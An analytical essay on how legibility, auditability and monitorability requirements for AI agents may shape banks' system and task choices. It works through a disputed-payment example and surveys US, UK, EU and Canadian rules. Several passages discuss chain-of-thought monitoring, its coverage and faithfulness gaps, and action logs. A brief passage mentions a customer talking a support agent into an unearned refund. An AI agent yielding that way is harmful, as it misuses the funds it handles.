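# Legibility requirements and the tasks organizations automate with AI agents

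## What it means to ask that an agent's actions be legible

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task over several steps. It uses tools such as databases, email and payment systems, and it has some choice over what to do next. When an organization uses an agent, regulators, auditors, clients or the organization's own risk staff may want to see what the agent did and why. A legibility requirement is any demand to see this, whether it comes from a law, a supervisor, a contract or an internal policy.

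Legibility requirements might push an organization toward simpler and weaker systems for a given task, because people find those easier to follow (the architecture effect). They might also push it to automate only the tasks that are easy to check (the task effect). People use the terms in these claims loosely, so it helps to define them with an example first.

### A disputed payment

Suppose a customer of an American bank finds a $420 transfer on her statement and tells the bank that she never made it, and the bank gives her claim to an AI agent. Banks already use agents for related work. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) describes one at BNY that can read a fund manager's email about an unsettled transfer and pull the records. The number of disputes gives banks a reason to automate them too. Visa processed 106 million in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, and now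 sells AI tools that summarize merchants' documents for the bank staff who decide disputes (Visa, 2026).

Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, governs what the bank must do. Benton (2025), in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, sets out the procedure, and the agent's work would follow it roughly like this:

1. The agent reads the customer's notice. It checks that the notice identifies her and her account, gives her reason for suspecting an error, and arrived within 60 days of the statement.
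2. It gathers records: the transfer itself, the recent history of the account, and the payee's location relative to the customer's home and the area where she usually spends.
3. It tracks the deadline. The bank has ten business days, or 45 calendar days if it provisionally credits her account in the meantime.
4. It reaches a finding. The burden of proof lies with the bank, so unless the bank can establish that she authorized the transfer, the transfer counts as unauthorized.
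5. It acts and reports. If she is right, the bank must correct the error within one business day. If the bank finds no error, it owes her a written explanation within three business days and, under the statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 1693f*, copies of every document it relied on if she asks for them.

An agent's action path is the full sequence of its inputs, tool calls, outputs and written reasoning. The written reasoning, if there is any, is called the chain of thought, and is the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts or answers. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident logs, counts every tool call, approval, delegation and outside effect as an action, and treats the ordered sequence of actions as the unit of harm. In the payment case, for example, opening an account history and sending a letter are each harmless, but sending one customer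 a letter that contains another customer's history is a breach that can't be detected from either step alone.

A bank can build this agent in two ways. In a fixed workflow, the model summarizes the claim, compares the locations, and drafts the letter in an order that people set in advance. In an open-ended agent, the model plans and orders the steps itself. It might find that the payee resembles one the customer paid in March, look up that payment, and then go back for the login records. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Building effective agents*, makes the same distinction but reserves the word "agent" for the open-ended design. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where they provide predictability, and open-ended agents for work where nobody can predict the number of steps.

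For disputed payments, the duty to explain favours a fixed workflow, but the duty to investigate properly may favour an open-ended design. A reviewer has to learn a fixed order of steps only once, which makes the written explanation easier to produce for each claim. But under the official commentary that Benton quotes, the investigation a bank owes "may vary depending on the facts and circumstances", and the bank cannot rely on the payment instructions alone if its other records could help settle the claim. A bank could fall short of that standard if the designers of its workflow did not think to include the login records.

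### Legibility and its neighbours

Legibility is easy to confuse with four other properties.

| Term | What it measures | In the disputed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | How well a competent person can follow an action path and see why the agent took each step | A disputes analyst reads the file and sees why the agent looked up the payee and why it denied the claim |
| Explainability | How well someone can describe the mechanism that turns a model's inputs into its outputs | A data scientist shows which features of the transfer raised its fraud score |
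| Auditability | How well a third party can reconstruct and test, afterwards, what the system did | An examiner establishes which records the agent opened before the denial, and that nobody has since altered the log |
| Monitorability | How accurately a monitor can tell a stated property of the agent's behaviour from what the agent leaves visible | A second program flags every denial in which the agent never opened the account history |
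| Verification cost | What it costs to find out whether a piece of work is right, whoever or whatever produced it | Confirming the amount of a refund takes seconds; confirming that the customer made the transfer may take weeks, or prove impossible |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, lists legibility among ten principles for managing agents. The report usefully distinguishes legibility, which means that people can understand an agent's actions, from auditability, which means that people can reconstruct them. It also quotes the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation". Those mechanisms are different from the steps an agent takes on a task. Someone could know a lot about how a model weighs its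 inputs and still not know why the agent opened the login records at the fourth step of handling a particular claim.

Legibility also depends on the reader. The Singapore report lists deployers, operators, users and affected outsiders, and these people need different things from the same file. The customer wants a page she can understand, while the analyst wants to see each record the agent opened and what the agent took from it. An action path can therefore be legible to the analyst but not to the customer, so a "competent person" means someone competent for the role in question.

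Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, assess only the chain of thought. They grade it from 0 to 4 on legibility, meaning whether a person with the user's language skills can follow it, and separately on coverage, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning that a person with the user's expertise would need to reach the same answer. A note such as "payee within usual area, claim denied" would score well on legibility and badly on coverage. A reviewer who wants to see why an agent took each step needs both. Neither scale measures faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the computation that produced the answer, or the quality of the reasoning. A confused argument still gets full marks for legibility if a reader can follow it.

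Monitorability is less demanding, because a monitor needs to answer only one stated question and need not be a person. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, describes action-only monitoring, which covers what a system does and ignores its reasoning. It works where the action itself shows the harm. For example, a simple program could catch an agent that sends a refund to an account unconnected with the claim, even if nobody could follow how the agent came to do it. Researchers can also quantify monitorability, as in OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*.

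Auditability in the table concerns the stage after an incident, when someone outside the system wants to know what happened. Taylor calls work at this stage "investigating" and uses "auditing" for tests that developers run before deployment.

### Process and outcome

Legibility is a property of an agent's process and is separate from how easily its outcome can be checked. An organization can have either without the other. The payment agent produces some results that are easy to check and some that are hard to check. Anyone can confirm that $420 reached the right account, but the bank may never learn whether the customer made the original transfer. She may have forgotten it, a relative may have used her phone, or she may be lying.

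When a reviewer can't establish whether a customer's claim is true, they can only judge the investigation. American rules accordingly bar a bank from denying a claim without a reasonable investigation, though Benton notes that the bank may skip it if it corrects the error as the customer alleged it. A bank therefore has to explain very little when it refunds a claim and much more when it refuses one. It might respond by letting its agent pay small claims at once while people handle every refusal, which would be a small instance of the task effect. The agents described in American Banker's *Visa, Mastercard accelerate AI tools for businesses* pick out low-value disputes, so software for this sorting exists.

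A legible process can also end in a poor decision. In the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank overlooked key element of customer’s complaint about failure to act* (2026), a New Zealand customer bought event tickets through an app, found extra fees on his card, and asked his bank to recover the difference. The bank refused, saying the tickets were non-refundable and the merchant had disclosed the charges before he paid. Its reasons were easy to follow, but the bank had overlooked a key element of his complaint.

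On the outcome side, Anthropic singles out coding and customer support as work that suits agents, because automated tests can check code and a company can count how many support queries it resolved. But that count also includes queries where a customer talked the agent into a refund she had no right to. Many outcomes are easy to measure in ways that don't check whether the work is right, and only such a check affects how hard the work is to verify.

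### Three hard cases

A checking program can verify a mathematical proof line by line if the proof is written in a formal language. An AI system might find such a proof after days of search, through thousands of abandoned attempts that no mathematician could follow. The action path would be about as illegible as a path can be, but verifying the proof would take almost no effort. A legible path adds little for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem holds, and the same is true for software that comes with a machine-written proof of its properties. People still have to confirm that the theorem as stated is the one they meant, because the checker will accept a sound proof of the wrong statement. The proof also provides no evidence about the agent's conduct during the search, such as which systems it logged into, so an organization that cares about conduct still needs some view of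 the path.

A log can record every action an agent takes without recording its reasons. The payment agent's log might show that it opened the claim, fetched 90 days of transactions, queried the payee's location, and set the status to "denied", with a time for each action. The analyst would have a complete list of actions but still couldn't see why the claim was denied. Designers can end up with such a log even when they want the reasons. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a set of design patterns for agent software, includes an audit trail meant to capture why an agent acted as well as what it did, but the sample code stores only a time, a session, the action's name and its phase.

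Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set five conditions for auditability. An auditor must be able to recover the actions that matter, see the phases around them (retries, blocked attempts, approvals), decide from the record whether the agent kept to policy, trace who or what was responsible, and trust that nobody has altered the record. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field that every relevant step in the record lacks, nobody can decide from the record whether the agent kept the rule, however many events the log holds. Whether a complete log is auditable therefore depends on what the examiner needs to check. From the payment log, an examiner can tell whether the agent fetched the account history before the denial. But if the bank's policy requires a supervisor's approval and the log has no field for approvals, the examiner cannot tell whether the agent complied.

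Interpretability seems to depend less on recording enough fields for each action than Nian and colleagues suggest. Unless the agent's reason is one of those fields, an analyst could have every query and every returned value and still not know how the agent interpreted them. She can guess when there are four steps, but not when there are four thousand.

The last case is a rule engine. CommBank (2026), the Australian bank, has deployed an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and generates rules to help intercept them. After some years, a system of this sort might have 40,000 rules, each as plain as "hold the payment if the payee is new, the amount exceeds $2,000 and the device is unfamiliar". Any single decision would be legible, because an analyst could list the rules that fired. But nobody would understand the engine as a whole well enough to say what a new rule would do in combination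 with the others, or which kinds of customer the rules jointly treat badly.

The engine can thus meet a legibility requirement about individual decisions and fail one about its overall behavior. A customer who wants to know why the bank held her payment can get a full answer. The bank's model risk management staff, who document, validate and monitor models whose errors could cause loss, need to know how the engine behaves across all payments, and they cannot learn that by reading 40,000 sentences, however readable each one is. Replacing a learned model with rules therefore does not always make a system legible, because a system made of simple parts can still be complex.

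### The two effects as arguments

With the terms fixed, the architecture effect becomes an argument with three premises, each open to its own test.

1. Some uses of agents face a legibility requirement. Binding rules or contracts that demand reasons for an agent's steps would support this; it would lose force if reviewers mostly accept a bare log or a test score.
2. Meeting the requirement costs more with a more capable system than with a simpler one. A comparison on the same task and to the same standard of explanation would support this if the stronger system needed more review time or lost more performance, and would count against it if the stronger system explained itself just as cheaply.
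3. The extra cost is large enough to change which system the organization chooses. The best support would be organizations that had a better system available and turned it down because they could not explain its actions; the same choice by organizations under no such requirement would count against it.

If all three hold, organizations facing the requirement use simpler and weaker systems than they otherwise would. But a simpler system does not have to use a weaker model. A bank, for example, can run the most capable model on the market inside a fixed workflow. The order of steps is then legible, though the model's judgement within each step may not be. Evidence that organizations prefer fixed workflows therefore does not by itself show that they settle for weaker models.

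The task effect shares its first premise with the architecture effect and differs in what varies, which is now the task.

1. Some uses of agents face a legibility requirement.
2. Meeting the requirement costs more for some tasks than for others, and least where the result is easy to check. Records of review time across tasks, held to one standard of explanation, would support this if they showed such a gap, and would undermine it if they showed none.
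3. The extra cost is large enough to change which tasks the organization automates. A sharper tilt toward easily checked tasks in organizations that face the requirement than in similar ones that do not would support this, and an equal tilt in both would count against it.

The second premise doesn't explain why a legibility requirement, which concerns the process, would steer an organization toward tasks whose outcomes are easy to check. The most likely explanation is that reviewers are less strict about reasons when they can see for themselves that the result is right. Some reviewers are, but where a rule requires reasons whatever the result, as with a refused claim under Regulation E, an easily checked outcome does not satisfy it. The effect on which tasks organizations automate should be strongest where reviewers accept a check on the result in place of an account of the steps.

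Even when no regulator or anyone else demands legibility, an organization has good reason to start with work it can check and to prefer a simple design that fails less often, because checking costs money and an unreliable agent needs more of it. The third premise is therefore the hardest to establish in both arguments, since reliability, the capability of the available models and regulation can all lead to the same choice.

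Two rival claims reject the arguments in different ways. The first is that legibility requirements change little, because few uses face a strict one, compliance costs little, or organizations choose on reliability and capability before anyone asks about explanation. Evidence that strictly and lightly regulated organizations use similar systems for similar tasks would support this claim, and a clear difference that reliability cannot explain would count against it.

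The other rival hypothesis predicts the opposite effect. If a reviewer can follow an agent's steps, she can find its mistakes faster, so legibility reduces the effort of verification and makes it worthwhile to automate tasks that people would otherwise have kept. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives this some support, as it judges that uncertainty about agents' reliability, security and trustworthiness has become a barrier to adoption. The hypothesis would be stronger if organizations gave agents harder or more consequential work once the action paths became readable, and weaker if review times and the range of automated tasks did not change.

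## What bank rules on model risk require

Both arguments assume that some uses of agents face a legibility requirement. Banks are a good place to test this assumption, because American supervisors have told them since 2011 how to document, test and challenge the models they rely on. But that guidance long predates agents built on language models, and the supervisors left agents out when they replaced it in April 2026.

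### The 2011 guidance

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Fed's covering letter. It defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be judgements as long as the output was quantitative.

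A credit score is plainly a model in this sense. The agent that handles disputed payments is a doubtful case because it produces a finding and a letter, so a bank could have argued that it was not a model. However, the agencies added in a footnote that more qualitative approaches should also have a rigorous control process. Suppose the bank did treat the agent as a model.

The bank would then need to subject the agent to what the agencies called "effective challenge", which meant critical analysis by informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get them addressed. These validators should not have built the model, should not use it, and should have no stake in the outcome. Developers could run some of the tests themselves if an independent party reviewed the work. If the validators found flaws too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model. This gave banks a formal way to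 make the choice that the architecture effect predicts.

Validation had three core elements, and documentation supported all of them. The questions in this table are examples of what a validator might ask.

| Element | Of a credit score | Of the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness: evidence for the design and its assumptions, and a comparison with alternatives | Why does the score use the ratio of debt to income, and does published research support that? | Why may the agent choose its own steps, and what would a fixed workflow miss? |
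| Ongoing monitoring: checks that inputs, code and use remain as intended, with benchmarks and an analysis of overrides | Has the mix of applicants changed? How often do loan officers overrule the score? | Which records does the agent open now that it did not open last quarter? How often do analysts reverse its denials? |
| Outcomes analysis: a comparison of outputs with what actually happened | Did the applicants with poor scores default more often? | Did the customers whose claims the agent denied in fact authorize the transfers? |
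| Documentation: enough detail for a newcomer to understand how the model operates, its limits and its key assumptions | An equation, a list of variables and the test results | The instructions, tools and permissions, and whatever the provider discloses about the language model |

Nearly all of this concerns the model as a whole rather than single decisions. The bank had to be able to explain how the model worked, and it had to log changes to the code so that someone could audit them. SR 11-7 therefore mostly required explainability, with some auditability, and was only loosely a legibility requirement as section 1 defined it.

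The agencies also wanted the rigour of validation to match the complexity and materiality of a bank's models, with materiality meaning a model's importance to the bank's decisions and finances. A bank could reduce its validation work by choosing a simpler model or by using a complex one for something less important. The agencies did not tell banks to prefer simple models in the guidance, and they warned banks not to use caution as an excuse for failing to improve a model.

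### Where agents fit badly

A credit-scoring model turns each set of inputs into one number. A validator can change one input slightly, see how far the number moves, and look for jumps that suggest the model is unstable. The 2011 guidance relied heavily on this method, called sensitivity analysis. An open-ended agent has no fixed set of inputs, because what it reads at one step determines what it looks up at the next. If it can choose among eight tools at each of ten steps, there are 8<sup>10</sup>, or about a billion, possible sequences of tool calls, even before counting what it types into each tool, so a validator can test only a sample.

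A fixed workflow is much easier to test than an open-ended agent. It has only a handful of paths, and the validator can test each step separately, for example by changing the payee's location by a few miles and checking whether the location comparison changes. This supports the second premise of the architecture effect, that a more capable system takes more work to justify, but only for the choice between a workflow and an open-ended agent, since either can run on the strongest language model.

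Agents also give different answers to the same question from one run to the next. Suppose a validator runs an agent once on each of 500 old claims with known answers, and it gets 450 right. The agent might be consistent and always fail on the same 50 claims, perhaps because those customers wrote in Spanish. Or it might be erratic, with a 10% chance of failing on any claim. A second run would distinguish the two, because a consistent agent would repeat all its findings, while an erratic one would change its finding on about 90 claims (the chance of one right and one wrong answer is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%). The bank needs to know which kind it has because it could send Spanish-language claims to its staff, but it couldn't predict which claims an erratic agent would get wrong. Banks can therefore still validate a non-deterministic agent, but they have to pay for repeated runs.

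Changes by the vendor may be harder to deal with. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank had to validate its own use of a vendor's model, relying more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking if it could not see the code, and to validate again after material changes. The provider of a rented language model may alter it or withdraw a version at short notice. If validation takes three months and a new version arrives every four, the bank must either run versions that its validators have not finished testing or spend most of its time on an old one. The old version is the more careful choice, but it is usually weaker. The architecture effect would then apply to the choice of model as well as to the design around it.

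Outcomes analysis depends more on the task. Borrowers repay or default, so a lender eventually learns whether its credit score was accurate. A bank may never learn whether it decided a disputed transfer correctly. It could count the denials that customers overturn on appeal, but that leaves out everyone who gave up. A bank that took outcomes analysis seriously would find it easier to approve the same agent for matching invoices to payments than for judging disputes. This would pull the bank toward automating invoice matching, which is an example of the task effect.

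### The April 2026 replacement

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance. The Federal Reserve's covering letter is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13, introduces the guidance to national banks. The bulletin also rescinds the OCC's handbook booklet on model risk, its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, and a 2021 statement on the models banks use against money laundering.

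The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* now defines a model more narrowly, as a "complex" quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as the sums in a spreadsheet. It also excludes deterministic rule-based processes, unless such a theory underpins their design or use.

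The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving." The agencies do not claim that these systems are safe or that they fail to meet the definition of a model. The guidance still covers other machine learning. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models.

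The agencies also relaxed their expectations for the remaining models. In 2011 they called for a review of each model at least once a year, but the new text sets no fixed interval. Validators may use interpretability measures or benchmarks when evaluating a model's theoretical construction is impractical. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete if it takes more care over the model's limits. The agencies now expect "adequate documentation" instead of documentation that would let a newcomer understand the model. Each change makes an opaque statistical model somewhat easier to justify.

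The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism. SR 11-7 was also guidance, but it referred to "supervisory expectations" that banks needed to meet.

The agencies also promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information about model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. They had apparently not done so by early December 2026.

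### What the exclusions reward

The guidance now excludes the simplest systems and some of the most complex ones, but still covers the statistical models between them. An example with invented figures shows the possible effect. A bank wants to rank incoming disputes by how likely they are to involve fraud. Validation would cost $80,000 a year for a statistical model and $150,000 for an agent, and the bank does not validate rules.

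| System | Yearly saving before validation | Saving if the bank validates the model and the agent | Saving if it validates only the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Statistical model | $260,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| Agent | $280,000 | $130,000 | $280,000 |

If the bank validates both the statistical model and the agent, it chooses written rules, the weakest of the three systems, which is the architecture effect. If it follows the 2026 scope and validates only the statistical model, it chooses the agent, even if controls for the agent cost up to $80,000 a year. Excluding agents from validation therefore counteracts the architecture effect, although excluding rules still contributes to it because the bank would choose rules over the statistical model.

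The exclusions might also change how banks combine systems. If an agent calls a separate fraud model for a score, the guidance covers that model. If the agent instead judges the likelihood of fraud directly from the records, the guidance covers no part of the system, even though the agent is harder to test than a fraud model the bank could back-test. It is also unclear whether the guidance covers some rules. An American bank might use an agent to generate fraud rules from patterns in its data, as CommBank does. The rules would run deterministically, but one could fairly argue that statistical theory underpins their design.

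I would expect these incentives to be weaker in practice than in the table.

Supervisors don't criticize a bank solely for skipping the validation of a statistical model, so the $80,000 is largely a voluntary cost. Large banks have spent fifteen years building validation teams and internal policies around SR 11-7. If a bank's own policy still defines models broadly, its agents go through validation even if the agencies' guidance excludes them.

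### Do general duties fill the gap?

Those who think the exclusion matters little point out that all of a bank's other duties still apply when it uses agents. Two footnotes in the guidance support this view. In one, the agencies tell banks to let their existing risk management and governance practices determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. In the other, they reserve the right to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

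Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must still confront the risks of generative and agentic AI. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to check that these systems operate safely. An article in American Banker places agents under every existing governance function, from procurement and records management to internal audit. It proposes testing whether a bank could name the one person accountable for each agent in a critical process without first making a phone call.

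Supervisors do ask about agents and other AI. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now bring up AI in every routine examination, sometimes in writing, and press banks on its use in lending, customer verification and sanctions screening. So far they have asked mainly to gather facts and have not required particular practices.

The reply is right that agents are regulated, but a general duty to operate safely and soundly doesn't settle whether anyone must be able to follow an agent's steps. A bank might meet that duty with spending limits, a low error rate and an accountable executive. Enforcement is uncertain too. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism.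 If examiners can seldom criticize a bank, the general duty will probably have little influence on which system the bank buys. Other laws do require reasons for particular decisions, whether or not an agent counts as a model. For example, a lender must give an applicant it turns down a notice explaining why.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

In November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), a framework for its own examiners. The title comes from the current administration's term for AI. The OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance covers the rest. Its sixteen components include permitted use, human control, vendor risk, testing, and documentation and auditability.

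Its approach to risk differs from that of SR 11-7. A bank may classify a use of AI by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank gives the system, and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

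In the disputed payment example, a ten-line program that refunds every claim under $50 might therefore need tighter controls than an advanced language model that drafts letters for an analyst to approve. If the bank replaced an agent with written rules but used them to move the same money, the system's classification might hardly change. The bank could lower the risk by narrowing the system's permissions or having a person approve each refund. Simplicity may still help a little. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability among the factors in the classification, along with reversibility, autonomy and the sensitivity of the data.

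The framework favours tasks with low stakes, whereas the task effect predicts a preference for tasks that are easy to check. Low-stakes tasks are not always easy to check. For example, an internal memo on the outlook for commercial property has small immediate consequences but is very hard to verify. A large transfer to a known account is easy to verify, even though its consequences are large. If banks mostly give agents low-stakes work, that alone would not show that they prefer work they can check.

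The framework also addresses some of the ways agents fit badly into SR 11-7. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, it has banks adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation to non-determinism and to models that a vendor continuously updates. The summary does not specify how many repeated runs are enough or how long a bank may keep using an old version.

The OCC's framework does not bind banks or set supervisory expectations for them, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) adds that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. But the law firm Morrison Foerster tells its clients that the framework offers insight into what examiners may consider. A bank that expects examiners to ask about auditability has a reason to prepare answers.

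### State, British and Canadian approaches

State banking agencies have taken a similar approach. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published an optional set of questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September 2026. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, most of them far below the $30 billion threshold, so the playbook reaches many banks for which the federal guidance has little relevance.

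The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's statement on model risk, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, which makes it harder to argue that an AI agent isn't a model. Under the statement, banks should also consider applying parts of the framework to complex rule-based methods that materially affect their decisions. Banks rank models by materiality and complexity, and may rate a model as more complex if it is hard to explain.

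The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, looks more at what an agent does. It set out its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the regulator worries mainly about agents that not only give information but also move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Firms must work out which of these activities need authorization. The two regulators and the Bank of England also jointly issued a set of practices that month. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) describes them as non-binding and reports the regulators' warning that AI leaves less time between the discovery of a software flaw and an attack. These practices have little bearing on whether a person can follow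 an agent's steps.

Canada has gone furthest in the opposite direction from the April 2026 guidance. Its banking supervisor published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027 for all federally regulated financial institutions. The guideline's definition of a model expressly includes AI methods, and institutions rate each model on factors including its importance, complexity and autonomy.

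| Document | Treatment of agents | What increases scrutiny | Likely pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (US, 2011 to April 2026) | Doubtful | Complexity and materiality | Toward simpler systems, and toward tasks with observable outcomes |
| SR 26-2 (US, from April 2026) | Outside | Complexity and materiality, for the models still inside | Away from statistical models, toward rules or agents |
| OCC examiner framework (US, November 2026) | Inside, without expectations for banks | Consequences, transfer of agency, weak human oversight | Toward low-stakes tasks and narrow permissions |
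| SS1/23 (UK) | Probably inside | Materiality and complexity, including poor explainability | Toward simpler systems |
| FCA approach to agents (UK, November 2026) | Inside | Moving money, borrowing, investing | Toward agents that inform and do not act |
| E-23 (Canada, from May 2027) | Inside | Importance, complexity and autonomy | Toward simpler systems and closer supervision |

SS1/23 and E-23 thus give the architecture effect its best regulatory support, since under them a bank that chooses a more complex system can expect more work. In the United States, that support weakened in April 2026, at least for agents. Comparing what banks deployed before and after that date may be useful, but some banks will show little change whatever effect the rules have. For example, several large Canadian banks own American ones, and a group that runs a single model policy across both countries will still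 have to satisfy E-23.

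## Legal duties to give reasons, keep logs and let people intervene

Guidance on model risk puts pressure on banks, but statutes are legally binding, and some also cover employers and phone companies. Statutes can impose three duties that people often group together as "transparency": giving a person the reasons for a decision about her, keeping records from which someone can later reconstruct events, and letting a human understand the system and stop it. An agent can meet one duty and fail the others. For example, a lender's agent could send every refused applicant an accurate reason while keeping no log and running too fast for anyone to interrupt.

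### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the main American statute against discrimination in lending. Under the Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit, closes an account or worsens its terms must give the customer an adverse action notice with either the specific reasons or instructions for getting them.

In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, collects the rules on what counts as a specific reason. The lender must give the principal reasons, and it can't just cite its internal policy or say that the applicant's score was too low. The reasons must be the factors that the lender actually considered, so ticking the nearest box on a sample form is not enough. But the lender doesn't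 have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If the age of the car the applicant wanted to buy was a principal reason, the notice must include it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender with a points-based score can find its reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose an applicant got 20 points for income, 10 for time in her job and 5 for the age of the car, while applicants just above the pass mark averaged 35, 12 and 18. Her shortfalls are 15, 2 and 13, so the notice would name her income and the age of the car.

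If an agent reads her payslips and bank statements and then decides, the lender has no points to compare. The lender could ask the agent for its reasons, but the answer might be fluent and still not describe what drove the decision. The CFPB has similarly said that explanations lenders generate after a decision only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate them. A safer design would have the agent collect and check the documents and leave the decision to a points-based score. This is a mild form of the architecture effect, because only the component that decides has to be simple.

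The CFPB came as close as any American regulator has to ruling out a type of system when it concluded in the 2022 circular that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so means they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) told lenders that use AI not to rely on the sample checklist where its reasons don't fit. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025) that covered dozens of other documents. The agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it would not prioritize enforcement against firms that departed from the guidance in the meantime.

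The duty itself comes from the statute and the regulation, and both still apply. The CFPB amended Regulation B effective July 21, 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* do not affect the notices. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the bureau restated the duty in a "Circular 2026-03" in May 2026. No official publication appears to confirm this, and the description matches the 2022 circular so closely that Liput may have confused the two.

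The withdrawal therefore makes federal enforcement less likely but does not give lenders a defence. Applicants can still sue, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how applicants' lawyers can keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court. A lender more worried about lawsuits than about the CFPB has about as much reason as before to avoid a system it cannot explain.

Colorado will require more when its amended AI law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Banks must then disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that they must also show a customer all the data that AI used to deny her a loan or new account, and let her correct it. A fixed workflow might read the same twelve fields for everyone, but an open-ended agent might read 300 pages for one applicant and forty for the next,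 so the bank would need a record of which pages it used. This gives banks a reason to limit what an agent can read, though not how well it can reason. The duties also extend beyond the decision to lend, since the state's rules count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services, according to *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026).

### Reasons for automated decisions in the European Union

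Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions that involve no human and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives online credit and recruitment as examples. A company can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

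In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU settled what that phrase means in a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month. An operator refused a customer the contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, found that she could not afford it. The company told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally and gave her a score that implied very good credit. An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought she should get the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. To let her verify this information, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

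The Court instead held that the customer has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the decision meets that standard. The company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. If it believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The Court also held that EU law precludes an Austrian law that generally refused access in such cases.

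The law entitles a refused applicant to an account of the decision. An organization that gave her only the agent's full action path, a log of 4,000 steps, would therefore fail to explain the decision, even if every line were readable. Its staff might still use the path to help write the explanation.

The Court also suggested a kind of explanation that does not require understanding the system's internals. A national court could accept that a company had been transparent if the company told the customer how much a change in her data would have changed the result. A lender using an opaque agent can find this out by rerunning it with changed data. If the agent refuses her in 47 of 50 runs on her real application, but in only 9 of 50 when her monthly income is €300 higher, then income clearly mattered. Testing ten facts this way takes 550 runs, including the original 50, and would cost €110 at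 €0.20 a run. If the lender refuses 10,000 people a year and 2% ask for an explanation, it would pay €22,000 a year.

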